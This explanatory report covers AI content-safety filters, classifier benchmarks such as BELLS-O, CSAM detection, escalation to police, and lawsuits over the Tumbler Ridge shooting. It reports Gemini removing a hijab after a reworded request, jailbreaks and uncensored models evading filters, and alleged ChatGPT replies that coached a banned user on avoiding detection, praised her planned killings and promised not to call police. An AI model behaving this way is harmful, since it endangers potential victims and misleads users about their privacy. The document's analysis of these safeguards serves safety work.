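Better age checks would not resolve the advisers' objection, because it also concerns adults. The objection is partly reasonable, since a chatbot that flirts every night may be harder to give up than a novel. But adults can also become attached through ordinary affectionate conversation, which ChatGPT already allows. Keeping the ban also has a drawback, because people whom ChatGPT turns away may go to smaller companies. The Next Web notes that such companies already sell AI erotica and face less scrutiny.

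OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release an adult content option for ChatGPT. In September 2026 the option still had no launch date and ChatGPT's limits on erotica remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### The hijab test

A rule against degrading images requires somebody to decide what is degrading. In 2026 Julien Odoul, a far-right member of the French parliament, posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman crossing a street, altered to show her hair and bare arms instead of the hijab and full-length dress she was wearing. The caption meant "French liberty." Many women who wear a hijab would experience as a violation what Odoul presented as freedom. It is unclear what software produced the image.

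The Guardian asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman and published the results on October 1. ChatGPT and Grok removed it. Gemini first refused, citing consent, but removed the hijab when asked to make the woman look more "western." Claude, which had no image-editing feature, said it would not make such an edit, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026).

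ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress, but Grok offered to replace it with underwear. In January, xAI had banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but this woman was not real. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that ChatGPT distinguished between changing a head covering and exposing the body, though it later acknowledged that showing a woman's hair could violate her privacy or religious practice. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. The four companies declined to comment to the Guardian.

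The test used only a few requests, and a chatbot's account of its own behavior is not reliable evidence of how its developer trained it. Claude could not have made the edit, so its answer shows only what it wrote. The pattern still fits a standard against exposing skin, which gives less protection to someone who feels exposed without a headscarf.

A ban on removing religious clothing would close this gap but also block legitimate requests. A woman may want to see how she would look without her hijab, and a film designer may need images of the same actor with and without a turban. Consent would be a better basis for the rule, but a chatbot usually can't tell whether the person in a photograph is the one asking or has agreed to the edit.

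OpenAI's rule on likenesses partly avoids the question of what counts as intimate. It prohibits passing off a realistic fake picture of a real woman as genuine without her consent, so a picture showing her unveiled would break it whether or not anyone considers her hair intimate. The rule would not clearly cover the same picture if it were labelled as fake, though the woman might find it just as humiliating.

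## Filters that check prompts and outputs

Training cannot guarantee that a model will follow its content policy, so companies also use safety classifiers and other filters to check users' prompts and the model's replies. A filter can catch a harmful reply that training failed to prevent, and the company can change the filter without retraining the model.

### One request from start to finish

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes several points at which the company's service could stop a user who uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a version without her clothes.

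A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it finds a violation. If the request passes, a separate safety model examines the words and the photograph together, because each may look harmless alone. An office portrait breaks no rule, and neither do most requests to change someone's outfit. If they pass, the generator makes the picture, and the safety model examines the result before the man can see it. This last check matters because a generator can add nudity nobody requested, and a user can describe a forbidden scene in innocent words.

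*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier that reads only the user's prompt, before the chatbot answers. When such a filter blocks a prompt, the chatbot doesn't have to generate a reply, but the filter cannot check whether that reply would have been safe.

An output filter can check the reply itself, but it may do so too late. Chatbots usually display their answers as they write them, while OpenAI's moderation service scores a reply only once it is complete, according to OpenAI's *Moderation*. A developer must either make users wait or risk showing them harmful text before the score arrives. The service sometimes returns an error instead of a score, so the developer must also decide whether to show an unchecked reply.

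Once a filter finds a problem, the service can block the message, the obvious response to a request for a fake nude. It can rewrite the reply, for example by replacing dangerous advice with crisis support. It can warn the user, as ChatGPT does under a November 2026 policy when someone tries to find CSAM. The warning explains the consequences and directs the person to help, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The service can also log the message without interrupting, so staff can later look for a pattern in the account.

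OpenAI tested the whole image system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The table shows some of the results for one of the two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst.

| Subject of the prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sexual content** | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| **Violence and gore** | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| **Self-harm** | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
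| **All subjects** | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The generator answered most of the violent prompts with an acceptable picture, which left little for the filters to block. For sexual prompts, nearly all of the protection came from the filters. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the failure rates do not describe ordinary use. The number of failures is also small. The percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with one unsafe image getting through in a set of 193 prompts, compared with four for the previous version. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in how often the two versions showed unsafe images.

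### From a score to an action

Many safety classifiers score a prompt or output for each harm category and flag it if a score passes a threshold. For example, OpenAI's classifier flags a frame from a war film for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38.

Developers can also ignore these flags and set their own thresholds, with a different action at each level. A homework app might log any message that scores above 0.3 for violence and block those above 0.7. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also stops more harmless ones.

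Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a middle label, "controversial," which developers can treat as harmful (the strict setting) or harmless (the loose setting). Waibl and colleagues found that the larger version detected 94.9% of harmful prompts under the strict setting and 82.3% under the loose one. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that gives a numerical risk score instead, so strict and lenient products can use the same model with different thresholds.

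A threshold can also go out of date. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its classifier and warns that developers who rely on the scores may need to adjust their rules. After an upgrade, the same threshold could block more or fewer messages.

### Fixed labels and written policies

A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labeled under a policy. It infers the rules from these examples rather than from the policy's text. This makes it fast and means it needs little computing power, but a new rule requires new examples and more training. Developers use the same approach for narrow subjects, such as CBRN weapons.

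Newer classifiers can take a written policy as input each time they run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that reason about whether a piece of content breaks the policy and then give a verdict. A gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating without first collecting thousands of examples. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a similar model that accepts either a custom policy or a list of categories.

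OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning model that reads a policy, and reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power. To limit how much reasoning is needed in areas such as self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant conversations and sends only those to a reasoning model. It sometimes runs the reasoning model in the background, so users don't have to wait, and steps in if the model finds something unsafe.

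A longer instruction can make a language model less accurate at classifying prompts. Waibl and colleagues asked four general-purpose models to label prompts as harmful or harmless, with either a one-line instruction or a longer one that listed eleven types of harm. Three of the models were less accurate with the longer instruction. GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 93.9% to 89.8%. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved from 74.5% to 84.5%, so a developer would have to test the wording on the particular model.

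### Matching known abuse images

To detect CSAM, companies can also compare the hashes of pictures with those of known abuse images. A hash is a short string of data that acts as a fingerprint. An ordinary file hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which depend on how the picture looks. A typical program shrinks the picture, removes the color and records the pattern of light and dark. The hash therefore stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the picture.

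When a user uploads a picture, the platform computes its hash and looks for a close match on the list. The platform needs only the hashes, so it does not have to keep illegal images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to obtain both matching software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and a list of hashes. Lists are available from child-protection organizations, including the IWF and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting system for CSAM.

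Matching works well for pictures that people keep sharing, but it cannot recognize one that no organization has recorded, as *CaseLinker* (2026) points out. Image generators make this weakness much more serious because they can produce a new picture for every request. For example, a new fake nude made from a classmate's photograph is not on any list. Once an analyst has confirmed an AI-generated image and added its hash to a list, such as the one NCMEC keeps specifically for this material, matching can stop further copies, but the person who made the image can generate another in seconds.

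### Recognizing new abuse images

Companies find new abuse images with classifiers trained to recognize them. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that the company checks uploads with hash matching and a classifier from Thorn. Thorn (2026) reports that its detection service labeled more than 3.8 million files as suspected new CSAM in 2025. That figure counts files the classifier flagged, so it does not measure how many were illegal.

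OpenAI's CSAM classifier, released in November 2026, also indicates whether a picture may be AI-generated. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. If so, its flags are about twice as likely to be correct. At fal, a company that hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. The classifier is free, but an organization must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC to get approval, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

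A service can also combine simpler classifiers. One that detects nudity and another that estimates age could together identify a sexual image of someone who looks like a child, though neither task is easy. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three automated checkers with two people who labeled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. The checkers agreed with the people on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images. These figures cover unsafe images in general and don't show whether the checkers missed harmful images or flagged harmless ones.

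A service that uses an age estimator has to decide which results to treat as showing a child. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested several estimators by counting a picture as containing a child if the youngest estimated age was under 18. One reports only age ranges, including 10–19, so the researchers had to count 19-year-olds as children. Most of the estimators also rely on faces, so they may be unable to estimate the age of a child facing away from the camera. Even a good estimator will make many mistakes around 18, since a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can look the same age.

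Recognizing real people is even harder. Software can turn a face into numbers and compare it with reference photographs, which may protect an actor or politician whose pictures the company has on file. Protecting private people this way would require a face database of almost everyone, which would be a serious invasion of privacy. A simpler approach is to assume that anyone in an uploaded photograph is real and refuse all sexual edits. This protects classmates and colleagues without identifying them, but it also stops adults from making such edits to pictures of themselves.

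OpenAI's image test puts compromising depictions of real people in an "other" category, along with religious satire and jailbreak attempts, so it gives no separate result for fake nudes of real people. In that category, 1.64% of prompts led to an unsafe image.

Labeling images as AI-generated is less useful for abusive images than for political fakes. OpenAI adds identifying metadata and an invisible watermark to its images, which could help investigators recognize a synthetic picture. But *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) notes that many tools for making sexual deepfakes already label their output as fake, and the images still harm the people in them.

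### Why most flags can be wrong

Three measures describe how well a filter works. Sensitivity is the share of harmful messages that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Fal's 72% figure measures precision, so it does not show how many abusive images the classifier missed.

A filter can have high sensitivity and a low false positive rate but still have very low precision, because harmful messages are rare. For example, if a service received one billion messages, of which 10,000 were harmful, a filter with 95% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate would catch 9,500 harmful messages but also flag about one million harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

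The service then sends every flagged message to a slower check, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter alone** | 9,500 | About 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| **Filter, then slower check** | 8,550 | About 10,000 | 46% |

The slower check has a false positive rate ten times as high as the filter's, yet it raises precision greatly because it checks far fewer harmless messages. But the service now misses 1,450 harmful messages instead of 500. The calculation also assumes that the slower check is as accurate on messages the filter has flagged as on other messages. In practice, if the filter wrongly flags a harmless message, such as a murder scene from a novel, the slower check may well wrongly flag it too.

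The right response to a flagged message depends on the filter's precision. Blocking a million harmless messages out of a billion would annoy some users, but most could rephrase and continue. Reporting a million innocent people to the police would be a disaster, which is one reason companies have people review flags before taking serious action against an account.

Precision also varies between services. If 100,000 of the billion messages were harmful instead of 10,000, the same filter's precision would be about 9%. A classifier that does well on a site with a lot of abuse could therefore produce mostly false alarms on a school's homework app.

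OpenAI says people create more than three billion images a week with its tools, according to The Next Web. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about three million of them every week.

### The BELLS-O comparison

The most useful independent comparison is BELLS-O, which Waibl and colleagues released in June 2026 and later revised. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers, some of them specialized safety classifiers and others general-purpose language models given the same job. BELLS-O tested 24 systems on 1,400 prompts, with 100 for each of eleven harm categories and 300 harmless ones. It tested 23 on matching pairs of prompts and replies, leaving out hate speech. It tested the remaining systems only on detecting jailbreaks and related attacks.

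The table gives results for a selection of systems on the 1,400 prompts.

| System | Type | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt | Cost of 1,400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3Guard 8B, strict** | Specialized | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.18 |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.09 |
| **Ministral 3B** | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.04 |
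| **Lakera Guard** | Specialized | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| **GPT-5.2** | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.69 |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard-20b** | Specialized | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 | $0.11 |
| **OpenAI moderation service** | Specialized | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 | Free |
| **Llama Guard 4** | Specialized | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.07 |
| **ShieldGemma 2B** | Specialized | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.03 |

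The best specialized classifiers detected about as much as the best general models and were typically about five times as fast. Cost depended more on how the researchers ran a system than on its type. Processing many prompts at once reduced the cost of running Qwen3Guard from 18 cents to less than one cent.

A filter with a low overall score can still do well on particular harms. OpenAI's moderation service and gpt-oss-safeguard were almost equal on self-harm, at 87.4% and 86.5%, and on physical harm, at 95.0% and 96.4%. Much of the gap between them came from categories for which the moderation service has no label, such as privacy, where it detected 46.2% of harmful prompts and gpt-oss-safeguard detected 94.2%. A company worried only about violence and self-harm might reasonably choose the moderation service, which is free.

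The results for self-harm also support checking both prompts and replies. GPT-5.2 flagged only 66.6% of the harmful prompts about self-harm but 95.2% of the harmful replies. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 38.2% and 89.0%. This is possibly because a message about suicide can look like a request for help, which a model may not flag, whereas a reply with instructions is plainly dangerous.

With only 300 harmless prompts, a measured false positive rate of 0.0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.3%. In the invented example, a 1.3% rate would mean 13 million false flags instead of one million. The prompts were also clearly harmless, so a filter could let them all through and still flag a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's murder scene.

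BELLS-O tested prompts one at a time, so it does not show whether a filter would detect danger that builds up over a long conversation. Its researchers also found that their data favored a Mistral model. The model scored about 97% in an early run, apparently because an altered Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts and left traces of its style. After the researchers had those prompts paraphrased, the score fell to 94%.

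Determined users can still get past filters. Specialized jailbreak detectors look for these attempts, but all those tested in BELLS-O wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of the harmful ones but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2 had a better balance, detecting about 90% of the harmful requests and flagging about 16% of the harmless ones, but it was slower and more expensive.

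### Filters and downloaded models

The filters on a hosted service do not come with an open-weight model, because they are separate from its weights. Even if the developer supplies a filter, whoever runs a copy of the model can leave it out.

To test output filters for BELLS-O, for example, Waibl and colleagues needed 1,000 harmful replies. A well-protected chatbot should refuse to write these, so they used a downloadable model that someone had altered to remove its restrictions. OpenAI faced a milder version of the problem with gpt-oss-safeguard. It intended the models only for classifying content, but it also tested how safely they behave as chatbots because it could not stop people from using them that way.

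Open-weight filters help people who want protection. A school that runs its own chatbot can install Qwen3Guard on the same computer and check every message without sending students' conversations to another company.

Filters can also catch some harmful images after a downloaded model has produced them. If someone posts a fake nude on a social network, the network can check the upload with its own classifier. That may limit how many people see the picture, but it cannot stop someone from making it, keeping it or sending it through a private channel that nobody checks.

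## Reviewing accounts and warning the police

A user whose message is blocked can still hurt someone. When a filter finds signs that a user may be planning violence, a company can also have its staff read the conversation, close the account or call the police. A mistake can lead to a death or send police to an innocent person's home, and the staff usually have only the conversation as evidence.

### From a flag to a referral

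Escalation means passing a flagged conversation or account to human reviewers and, in some cases, to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Automated systems look for warning signs in what users write and how they behave. A trained reviewer reads whatever is flagged, along with the surrounding conversation, and checks the account for patterns. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case to investigators, who rate the danger against a set of criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. If OpenAI concludes there is an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police.

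People have to check a classifier's flags because most can be false when real threats are rare. A reviewer may recognize that a flagged message is part of a novel in progress or a bitter joke. But a reviewer cannot visit the user or find out whether they own a gun. There may also be too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

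When OpenAI closes an account for violence, it may also close the user's other accounts and try to detect any new ones. Users can appeal. If the ban stands, the person can no longer use ChatGPT to plan an attack, but the company won't see what they plan next. Unless it tells the police, the company may be the only one that knows of the danger.

In its policy, OpenAI mentions notifying the police only about harm to others. For people at risk of hurting themselves, it relies on crisis resources and alerts to parents, and in April it said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in the policy, but police officers at the door can frighten someone in a crisis and make the crisis worse.

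### How the threshold changed

OpenAI has loosened its test for calling the police since 2025. Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, quotes the 2025 policy. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the earlier and revised tests in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon.

| Date | Test for a referral | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|---|
| **June 2025** | "Credible and imminent planning" | Refers the case to the police |
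| **Later in 2025** | "An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "May refer" the case |
| **February 2026** | "Imminent and credible risk," even if the user has not discussed a target, means and timing | Refers the case |
| **April 2026** | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others," with the same flexibility | "We notify law enforcement" |

The largest change is that the test is now risk rather than planning. Someone can be dangerous without having told a chatbot whom they will attack or when, and a reviewer who waited for those details might wait too long. Every version still requires the danger to be imminent, which is hard to judge from a conversation. A person may spend a year writing about killing people before acting, and for most of that year an attack would not be imminent.

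OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company has more than a billion weekly users, so that is at most about one referral for every five million of them. OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so it is unclear from this number whether the looser test led to more referrals. It also did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or turned out to be mistakes. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures.

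Police can also ask OpenAI for user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026 and 146 other requests for content. It also lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but OpenAI chose its own test for reporting violence.

Anthropic also filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five concerned threats that users made in conversations with Claude, and the company gave police information identifying those users. In some cases, its security staff doubted that the threat was credible.

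In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a critical commentary, the consultant Brinsa (2026) argues that Anthropic has no published threshold for such reports. A company has an obvious reason to act quickly when its own employees are the possible victims, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it would act as quickly for a stranger.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

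In December 2024, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, told ChatGPT that she wanted to carry out a "historical shooting." Claims Journal's *ChatGPT Told Alleged Canada Mass Shooter She’d Be ‘Worshipped’* (2026) quotes the message from a lawsuit that includes long excerpts of her conversations.

OpenAI's automated system flagged her account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Reviewers examined the account, and the company closed it for breaking the usage policy. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police and decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026).

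The plaintiffs allege that the decision came from higher up. They say OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team, which includes specialists in threat assessment and counterterrorism, recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The company twice refused, according to the complaint as summarized in EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI says that, based on what it could see at the time, it did not identify "credible and imminent planning."

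Both could be true, since some employees may have favored a report while others thought the case did not meet the threshold. The more important dispute is about motive. The plaintiffs allege that executives feared handing over conversations that would expose the company to liability and lower its value. OpenAI denies this and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved in the decision. Internal messages from June 2025 would be much better evidence of motive than the conversations with ChatGPT.

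About two days after the ban, Van Rootselaar began using a second account, which she had opened in March 2024. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. The letter describes the system as looking for banned users who try to create a new account. If it did only that, it would have missed an account already more than a year old.

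The plaintiffs also allege that she told ChatGPT about the ban and the reason for it, and that ChatGPT responded by advising her on how to avoid detection. If she did disclose this, the conversation contained the information OpenAI needed to connect the two accounts.

The complaint quotes months of later conversations. In August and September 2025 she asked how the news would cover her if she killed a large number of people, and ChatGPT allegedly told her she would be "infamous" and "worshipped." It wrote stories in which she killed people, along with a mock news report and encyclopedia article about an imagined attack. The plaintiffs say it also gave her advice on firearms. When she repeatedly discussed attacking shopping malls, it allegedly replied, "I'm not calling the cops. I'm not turning you in."

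On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She wounded 27 people before killing herself. According to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), ChatGPT had sent its last messages to her that day, in a conversation about school shootings.

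### The response and the lawsuits

In a letter 16 days after the attack, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users. She also said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account under its revised test. OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on that test "several months ago," so probably before the attack. But the new test can help with old cases only if someone reviews them again. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

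Altman apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient." In February, Eby had argued for a national threshold for AI companies to alert the police, under which the decision would no longer depend on each company's own policy.

Seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in California on April 29, alleging that ChatGPT's design was dangerous and that the company chose not to warn the police (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). On September 2, people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints (OPB, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia has also sued (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

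*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits. A more detailed version of its defense became public in December. In it, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused requests more than 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that the shooter seek professional help, and that more than 10,000 messages mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff.

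The company had wanted to keep the quoted conversations sealed. It cited privacy, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits when providers may disclose users' messages, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). Judge Jacqueline Corley pointed out that neither the RCMP nor any other public agency in British Columbia had asked for them to be sealed. On December 3 she allowed most of the material to become public, with specific guidance on weapons and explosives redacted.

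Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant killed at the school, filed the amended complaint that quotes the conversations on December 8. The court will hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on February 11, 2027. It has not ruled on whether OpenAI is liable, and the plaintiffs have yet to prove their allegations.

US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy in the attack. They say she talked with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice and agreed not to call the police. If that is right, ChatGPT was not the only source of encouragement, and the woman, like OpenAI, had a chance to warn someone. That could complicate the question of causation.

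### The Florida State University and North Carolina suits

The widow of a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack. Law360 reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. She replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Sutton's (2026) *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* reports that a survivor filed a separate federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

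The North Carolina suit concerns a threat to one person. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports the allegation that ChatGPT strengthened a woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him and escaping punishment. In other suits, OpenAI has argued that what a chatbot writes is free speech, that product liability law does not cover it, and that the company is not directly responsible for users' crimes.

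| Case | Who was in danger | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| **Tumbler Ridge** | People at a school that, by OpenAI's account, more than 10,000 messages never mentioned | Amended complaint filed December 8, 2026; hearing on dismissal set for February 11, 2027 |
| **Florida State University, widow's suit** | People on a university campus | OpenAI moved to dismiss; the widow opposed the motion |
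| **Florida State University, survivor's suit** | People on a university campus | Complaint filed in August 2026 |
| **North Carolina** | The user's husband | Complaint filed |

### The comparison with therapists

US courts do not usually require one person to prevent another's crime, but they make exceptions for some special relationships. The best-known exception comes from a killing. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later.

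The California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that therapists must use reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. Many other states adopted versions of this duty. California later limited it to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A therapist chooses to treat a limited number of patients, has training in assessing them and can ask what they mean by a remark, whereas OpenAI knows almost nothing about most of its users. A duty to notice every threat would in effect require it to monitor all its users closely.

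The comparison with therapists is stronger once trained staff have read a conversation. By June 2025, human reviewers at OpenAI had examined Van Rootselaar's account to decide whether to refer it to the police. According to the complaint, some of the company's specialists concluded that it should be referred. OpenAI also had a written record of what she had said, which many therapists would not have. A court could therefore find that a duty begins when reviewers identify a serious danger, without requiring a company to find every dangerous user.

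A company could avoid that narrower duty by reviewing fewer conversations. The duty might also do little to help the Florida State University plaintiffs. If nobody at OpenAI had read the gunman's conversations before the attack, the plaintiffs would need to show that the company should have been reviewing them.

### Foreseeability

A court may also ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen the particular harm. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the California Supreme Court found no duty to warn a neighborhood about a released juvenile offender who had threatened to kill a child there but had not said which one. OpenAI's point that thousands of messages mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff fits this reasoning. But Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, and in a small town that would have given the police a good place to start.

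Both sides can cite the more than 1,800 refusals. They show that ChatGPT often declined to help, but also that OpenAI's own model repeatedly treated one person's requests as unacceptable. Some of those requests may have been for gory fiction, and a refusal does not necessarily alert a reviewer. Still, the more refusals OpenAI counts, the harder it is to argue that nothing about the account stood out.

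The North Carolina allegations come closest to *Tarasoff*, since the possible victim was the user's husband. OpenAI reported such a threat to the FBI in an earlier case in Florida. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. The FBI passed OpenAI's report to local investigators, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He had named a victim and a deadline, so his threat might have met even the strict test of June 2025.

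Even a timely warning may fail. The police knew about the man who later killed Tarasoff, but they released him. A report in June 2025 would have reached the RCMP eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack. Officers might have found no crime to charge the attacker with, but they could have spoken to her family and asked about guns in the house, which OpenAI could not do. It is unknown whether that would have prevented the attack.

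### Privacy and false reports

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone they know. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report users, many were furious, as Al-Sibai describes. The US Stored Communications Act already lets a provider voluntarily disclose messages when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Privacy is a weaker objection than it first appears for the Tumbler Ridge account, because OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations and the remaining question was whether to share them with the police.

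Users also need to know how private their conversations are. If ChatGPT did tell Van Rootselaar it would not turn her in, it made a promise that OpenAI's policy did not support. The same promise could mislead a harmless user into disclosing something a stranger would later read.

A mistaken report can do lasting damage. OpenAI has cited the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil as evidence that its referrals work. The authorities alleged that for two months he had written to ChatGPT about killing his son, who was eight, and about attacking the police. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. Rijo reports that the man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

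Without ChatGPT's replies, police may not be able to tell whether a user's words are a plan, a line in a role-play or an answer to a leading question. If the lawyer is right, investigators had to interpret the user's messages alone. Including the replies would be fairer to the user and would not slow down an urgent report. It would also show the police whether the chatbot had encouraged a plan. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI wanted to avoid that kind of disclosure.

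A legal duty to report could increase the number of false reports. If a company risks a lawsuit whenever it stays silent but almost never when it reports, its safest policy is to report anything doubtful. Even without such a duty, Anthropic has reported threats that its own staff doubted. Police who receive thousands of weak reports may take longer to reach the serious ones.

### People who need help

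Fear of being reported to the police may keep people from talking about violent thoughts. Many people have unwanted thoughts of hurting someone and never act on them. A new mother, for example, might be horrified by sudden images of harming her baby. A calm answer that encourages her to see a doctor could help her a great deal, but she is less likely to ask if she thinks the company might report her.

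Therapists made a similar argument against *Tarasoff*, and there is some evidence for it. Griffin Edwards, an economist, compared US states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and estimated in 2014 that mandatory laws increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have avoided treatment or hidden violent thoughts, and some therapists may have avoided risky patients. The estimate depends on how well the comparison accounts for other differences between states, and it may not apply to chatbots, which are not a substitute for treatment. But the result shows why a duty to warn might not save lives overall.

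Tumbler Ridge gives this argument little support, because a conversation that felt private allegedly drew Van Rootselaar away from help. According to the complaint, she did discuss her mental health, and ChatGPT at first encouraged her to seek treatment. But when she wrote that she hated hospitals, it allegedly told her to forget about them for now and added, "Just stay with me."

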